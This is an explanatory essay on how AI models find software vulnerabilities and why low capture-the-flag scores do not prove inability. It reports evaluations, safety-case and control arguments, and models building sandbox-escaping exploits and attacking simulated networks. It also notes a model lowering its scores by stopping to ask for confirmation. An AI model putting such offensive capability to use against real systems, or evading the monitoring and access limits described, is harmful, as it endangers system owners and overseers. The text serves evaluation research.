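Google's threat intelligence group counted 5,045 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to The Indian Express. Disclosures classed as high-risk grew faster, from 131 to over 350. AI searches presumably caused much of the increase, but the figures cover all software and all methods of finding flaws.

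Whether these searches make software safer depends on how fast maintainers can respond. On 8 November, Linus Torvalds, creator of the Linux kernel, wrote in his weekly update that a recent release contained "various AI fixes". He added that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true".

Torvalds's remark is independent evidence that AI-related fixes were reaching the kernel and that its maintainers were not simply falling further behind. It doesn't confirm OpenAI's total of 948, and he was careful not to claim that the trend was certain or would last.

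## What the finds imply about the capture-the-flag ceiling

People who treated a low capture-the-flag score as a ceiling on a model's ability relied on an argument with three premises:

1. The model scores low on capture-the-flag tasks.
2. Finding flaws in real software is at least as hard as solving those tasks.
3. The tests drew out the best the model could do.

Big Sleep's find in SQLite counts against the conclusion that a model with low capture-the-flag scores can't find flaws in real software, because Gemini 1.5 Pro had solved very few of the puzzles and still found a real flaw. The OpenSSL and Linux finds are much weaker evidence against it, because a fuzzer did the searching in OpenSSL and the model that found the Linux flaw was already good at the puzzles.

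Evaluators usually make this argument more carefully. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out one such version, published in November 2024, the month Google announced the SQLite and OpenSSL finds. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, which are structured arguments that the risk from a system is acceptable.

The template starts with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divides it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test. One is that the model can't help someone without technical expertise attack critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. A developer would support this claim with low scores on two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, one for discovering vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them.

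The second and third premises become claims that need their own evidence. The developer has to show that failure on the tasks predicts failure in reality, and that the testers tried hard enough to get good results from the model. Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", ways a claim could fail. For example, a company eager to release its model might choose tasks the model does badly on.

This version's conclusion is narrower because it concerns how much a model helps a novice attacker. One flaw that Google's specialists found with a model's help would not refute it.

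### Checking the premises

Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 3 of Cybench's 40 tasks, which fits the first premise. Nobody outside Google can check whether the premise holds for the OpenSSL case, because it is unconfirmed which model made the find.

The first premise is false for o3. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* came out in April 2025, a month before Sean Heelan announced his find. It reports that o3, given 12 attempts at each task, solved 89% of the high-school tasks, 68% of the collegiate ones and 59% of the professional ones. The previous December, o1 had solved 13% of the professional tasks. OpenAI attributed the improvement to better use of tools and long runs.

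OpenAI still concluded that o3 was below its threshold for high cybersecurity capability. It considered the professional score insufficient, and o3 had also failed two simulated network attacks. Pattern Labs, an outside tester, found that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. There was still some evidence of a ceiling, but it now came from harder tests.

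The second premise is hard to judge because a capture-the-flag puzzle usually requires an exploit, and none of the three early finds did. Big Sleep only had to produce a query that stopped the program, o3 had to explain the flaw correctly in writing, and the model in the OpenSSL case had to write a working fuzz target. The premise may therefore be true of attacking real software but false of finding flaws in it.

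The third premise was the weakest. Big Sleep gave Gemini better tools than Cybench provided, and as many runs as Google wanted to pay for. Both the task and the set-up changed, so the SQLite find doesn't show which of the last two premises was wrong. Naptime's results suggest that the set-up alone could have made a large difference.

Later tests showed more clearly how a test's set-up can hide a model's ability. OpenAI's o4-mini, a smaller model released with o3, solved 41% of OpenAI's professional tasks. But when Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested it on *CyberGym*, their benchmark of real vulnerabilities, it solved only about 2.5%. They looked into the low score and found that o4-mini often stopped to ask the user for confirmation. It also had only one attempt at each task, compared with 12 in OpenAI's test. GPT-5's score on a sample of the same benchmark rose from 7.7% to 22.0% when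 they let it reason at length.

The table adds two later finds for comparison. The Cybench scores for these two come from *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Find | Model | Capture-the-flag score at the time | Help from people and other tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite, November 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% on Cybench, one attempt per task | People chose SQLite and sorted its recent changes; a failed assertion exposed the flaw |
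| OpenSSL, November 2024 | Unconfirmed, possibly code-bison | None known | Google's software chose the function; a fuzzer triggered the flaw; people checked the crash |
| Linux ksmbd, May 2025 | o3 | 59% on OpenAI's professional tasks, 12 attempts per task | Heelan chose the code and the kind of flaw, and recognised the correct report |
| Linux NFS server, early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% on Cybench | A script suggested one file at a time; Carlini checked reports |
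| OpenBSD, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 100% on 35 of Cybench's tasks | People chose OpenBSD and checked the most serious reports |

### How much each early find counts against the ceiling

The SQLite find is the strongest counterexample of the three. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a low published score, and the agent itself decided what to read and wrote the query that exposed the flaw. But the score was above zero, so someone who accepted all three premises could still have expected the model to find an easy flaw occasionally. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative thought this flaw was relatively simple.

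The OpenSSL find is a weak counterexample because the model didn't need the skills that capture-the-flag puzzles test. The find is a good reason not to base a risk rating on puzzles alone, but it isn't evidence that the puzzles mismeasured the model's own security skills.

The Linux find is hardly a counterexample, because o3's performance on the kernel looks consistent with its puzzle scores once the number of attempts is the same. In Heelan's first experiment, o3 found the flaw he already knew about in 8% of runs. With 12 attempts, the number OpenAI allowed for each puzzle, it would have had about a 63% chance of finding that flaw at least once, close to its 59% score on professional puzzles. The close match is partly luck, since Heelan's figure comes from a single flaw and he had to pick out the right answers himself.

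### Why zero out of 40 doesn't mean zero

The formula for repeated runs also applies to a set of different tasks, such as the 40 in Cybench. If a model solves each task with probability *p*, independently of the others, it fails all 40 with probability (1 − *p*)⁴⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 7.2%. A score of zero out of 40 therefore rules out success rates above about 7% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones.

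Gemini's 3 out of 40 is just as imprecise. It is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1.6% to 20%.

A search of real software can also cover far more targets than the 40 in Cybench. OSS-Fuzz alone serves more than 1,000 open-source projects. If a model has a 0.1% chance of finding a flaw in each of 1,000 targets, the expected number of finds is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. At the same rate, the model would almost certainly score zero on Cybench.

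| True success rate | Chance of failing all 40 tasks | Expected finds in 1,000 targets | Chance of at least one find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.5% | 82% | 5 | 99% |
| 1% | 67% | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 7.2% | 5% | 72 | Almost 100% |

To rule out a success rate of 0.1% with the same confidence, a tester would need to see the model fail every one of about 3,000 tasks. No capture-the-flag suite mentioned so far is nearly that large. A low score can support the claim that a model will rarely find a flaw in any particular program, but the model could still find one somewhere in a thousand programs.

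The calculation assumes that real targets are like the test tasks, which is doubtful. Cybench's tasks varied widely in difficulty, and models without help solved none of the harder ones. If every flaw left in a mature project resembles the harder tasks, the average success rate over all 40 tasks is a poor guide to the chance of finding one.

Results on real targets may also not be independent. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model lacks some essential skill and fails on every target, and a 10% chance that it has the skill and succeeds on 1% of targets. The expected number of finds in 1,000 targets is still one, but the chance of finding anything is only about 10%.

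### A search with a known number of targets

CyberGym, by Wang and colleagues, provides data for checking the assumption. It contains 1,507 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz had found in 188 projects and developers had since fixed. In the main task, a model gets the code from before the fix, typically several hundred thousand lines, and a short description of the flaw. It has to produce an input that triggers a sanitizer in the old version but not in the fixed one. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 succeeded in about 9% of these tasks, and in 3.5% without the description.

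The researchers then had the same agent look for new flaws in the latest versions of 431 projects, which contained 1,748 programs to test. At a rate of 3.5% per program, GPT-4.1 would have found about 61 flaws. It found 7, a rate of 0.4%.

Part of the gap comes from counting, because several programs in one project can share a flaw. The rest is probably because every program in the benchmark contained a flaw that a sanitizer could detect, while many of the current programs may have had none left. OSS-Fuzz had already been testing them, and developers had been fixing what it found.

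The second premise therefore held for this search, since finding a new flaw in a current program was considerably harder than the equivalent test task, on which GPT-4.1 had already done badly. GPT-4.1 still found seven new flaws because it had enough programs to try.

With more reasoning, GPT-5 found 22 unknown flaws in the same projects, four of which GPT-4.1 had also found. GPT-5 had also scored higher on CyberGym, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the benchmark was "a reliable proxy for agents' real-world cybersecurity capabilities". Two models are weak evidence for that, but the result suggests that low scores can help predict which model will find more flaws, even when they are useless for predicting that a model will find none.

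The agents also found nine unknown flaws by accident during the benchmark. An agent trying to reproduce an old flaw sometimes produced an input that crashed the latest version of the program for a different reason. These nine flaws had been in the code for at least 969 days on average, compared with a few weeks in Big Sleep's case. By the time Wang and colleagues published, maintainers had patched 10 of the 34 flaws from the two searches.

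These results are better evidence against an absolute ceiling than the SQLite find, because the number of projects is public and the test and the search used much the same models, tools and approach. They are less direct evidence about capture-the-flag scores, because CyberGym uses real software.

### What a find leaves open

The success rate behind finds like those in SQLite and OpenSSL can't be calculated because the number of attempts is unknown. The announcement would have been the same whether the system succeeded once in 10 attempts or once in 10,000. A developer could use the tool every day at the higher rate, but at the lower rate it would be too expensive for practical use.

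Published successes also make models look more reliable than they are. If 100 teams each point a model at ten programs, and the model has a 0.1% chance of finding a flaw in each program, there is a 63% chance that at least one team finds a flaw. That team will probably write about it, while the others have nothing to announce. A reader who sees only the successful team's post could easily think the model finds a flaw in one program out of ten, which is a hundred times its real rate.

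Finding a flaw is also different from carrying out an attack. For the o3 system card, OpenAI built a small network resembling an online retailer's, with an attack route made up of known kinds of weakness. The model had to explore the network, work out the route and reach sensitive data. o3 failed both unaided and with hints about the plan, and succeeded only when OpenAI gave it part of the code for the solution. On a simpler network of two machines, o3 again needed the code.

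The same model that explained a subtle timing flaw in the Linux kernel couldn't complete an attack on a small simulated company. OpenAI's rating is compatible with Heelan's find because the rating was mainly about attacks. The ceiling argument goes wrong when someone concludes that a model can't find the flaw an attacker needs because it can't carry out the attack itself. Once the model has found the flaw, a skilled person can supply the remaining steps.

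### What happened to the scores

By 2026, the first premise was false for all the leading models. The table gives scores on Cybench and CyberGym. The scores for the four Claude models from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview come from the same online summary of Anthropic's card, whose page on CyberGym is also titled *CyberGym*. Machine Heart's *How GPT-5.5-Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* gives the last two scores, which come from an OpenAI announcement.

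| Model | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (best on Cybench in 2024) | 17.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (best without extended reasoning in 2025) | – | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | 83% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | – | 85.6% |

Anthropic stopped considering Cybench informative once its models solved every task. Mythos Preview was tested on only 35 of the 40 tasks because of technical difficulties with the rest, but its score is an average over single attempts, so it doesn't depend on repeated tries.

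All four models with scores on both benchmarks did worse on CyberGym. This supports the idea that real code is harder than puzzles, even when the model gets a description of the flaw. A high puzzle score could therefore overstate a model's ability with real code, while a low one could understate it. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in one of that year's hardest capture-the-flag competitions, where it came 25th and beat 93% of the human entrants, but its best score on CyberGym was 22.0%.

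The 51% for Opus 4.5 also seems inconsistent with Ben Asher and colleagues' statement that this model was close to solving every CyberGym task by late 2025. They may have allowed it more attempts. Differences in set-up probably explain some of the rise over time too, since Wang and colleagues limited each model to 100 steps per task and AI companies may have allowed more when testing their own models. But a rise from under 20% to over 85% in about a year is too large to attribute to test conditions alone, particularly as the same models were finding many real flaws.

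The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, saw a similar change in its tests. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. In April 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

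Even expert puzzles test skills one at a time, so AISI had also built a simulated attack on a company network, called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later finished in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

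AISI's test network had no defenders or security software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's risk ratings changed too. It revised its Preparedness Framework in 2025, and its system cards now report whether a model has reached a High or a Critical threshold. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

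- It can find and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems in real use, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

The early finds fall far short of the first condition, since none came with a published exploit that took control of a machine.

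In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. On 7 August, it wrote that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for an upcoming model called Astra. By 1 September, it had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why. Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, along with its *Safety overview* (2026).

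Some of the evidence came from ExploitBench, a benchmark that asks a model to write exploits for known vulnerabilities. Astra scored 100% on it. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen these vulnerabilities in its training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026. All of them were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 11.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

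The newer flaws may have been harder, but the drop from 100% is a good reason to be as wary of a perfect score as of a zero. During the same test, Astra also found two previously unreported flaws and used them in an exploit.

The rest of the evidence came from experts who tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it found several flaws that together gave an ordinary user full control. This is a much more direct test than a set of puzzles, because the targets were real and their makers had tried to protect them.

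It is less clear whether the evidence meets the threshold's exact wording. The threshold requires "many" systems, but OpenAI describes results for one browser and one operating system, along with the two flaws in V8. The threshold also requires the model to work without human intervention. Experts led the assessments, and OpenAI does not describe how much they helped. In a briefing reported in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI's Amelia Glaese used the looser phrase "without a person guiding each step".

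If OpenAI stretched its definition, though, it erred on the side of caution. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release and restricted access to the model's most advanced cyber capabilities. In 2024, the risk was that OpenAI would set a rating too low because its tests missed something.

### What evaluators now accept as evidence of inability

In August 2024, OpenAI gave GPT-4o a low cybersecurity rating because its demonstrated abilities didn't justify a higher one. Two years later, OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra when it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. For its strongest models, OpenAI had come to require evidence that the ability was absent, instead of treating it as absent until demonstrated.

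AISI also became careful about what it concluded from failed tests. In April 2026, Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which involves an industrial control system. AISI wrote that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck earlier, in the ordinary computer network. The model was also still making progress in AISI's simulations when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

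The caution was justified. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts the following month. Some of the improvement may have been luck, because even ten failures in ten attempts would have been consistent with a success rate as high as 26%.

Goemans and colleagues expect testers to keep improving the prompts, tools and control code until further work brings little gain before treating a failure as evidence of inability. If the concern is sophisticated attackers, testers should also fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the task). Someone independent should read the records of individual runs to check that the model failed because it lacked the ability, not because of something trivial like a missing Enter keystroke.

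Goemans and colleagues also want a safety margin. Attackers may have better data or methods than the testers, so a developer should set the threshold low enough that a model scoring below it wouldn't become dangerous with a moderately better set-up. To know what a score means in practice, the developer has to compare it with the scores of people of different skill levels on the same tasks. Such comparisons are expensive, and study volunteers may be less determined than real attackers.

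The tests have moved closer to real software. In the system card for its September 2026 models, Anthropic highlights results on ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and the ExploitGym benchmark. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem et al., 2026) uses 920 real vulnerabilities from 139 projects to test whether an agent can discover a flaw, demonstrate it and write a fix. AISI plans to run simulations with active defenders and to track how AI-driven searches perform on real systems.

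Astra scored only 42.4% on ExploitGym, a harder test, but treating that score as the limit of what it can do would repeat the mistake made in 2024. A larger test on real software supports firmer claims, but only about the targets, tools and number of attempts used. By the earlier calculation, a model that failed all 1,507 tasks in CyberGym could still have a success rate of 0.2%, enough for two finds in a thousand similar targets.

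Inability arguments remain useful for weaker models, especially when the claim is about completing attacks. OpenAI no longer made one for Astra, and instead argued that the model was safe to release because training, monitoring and limits on access would stop people, or the model itself, from using its abilities to cause severe harm. Goemans and colleagues call this kind of argument a control argument, and it needs different evidence. For example, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to bypass its restrictions on cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
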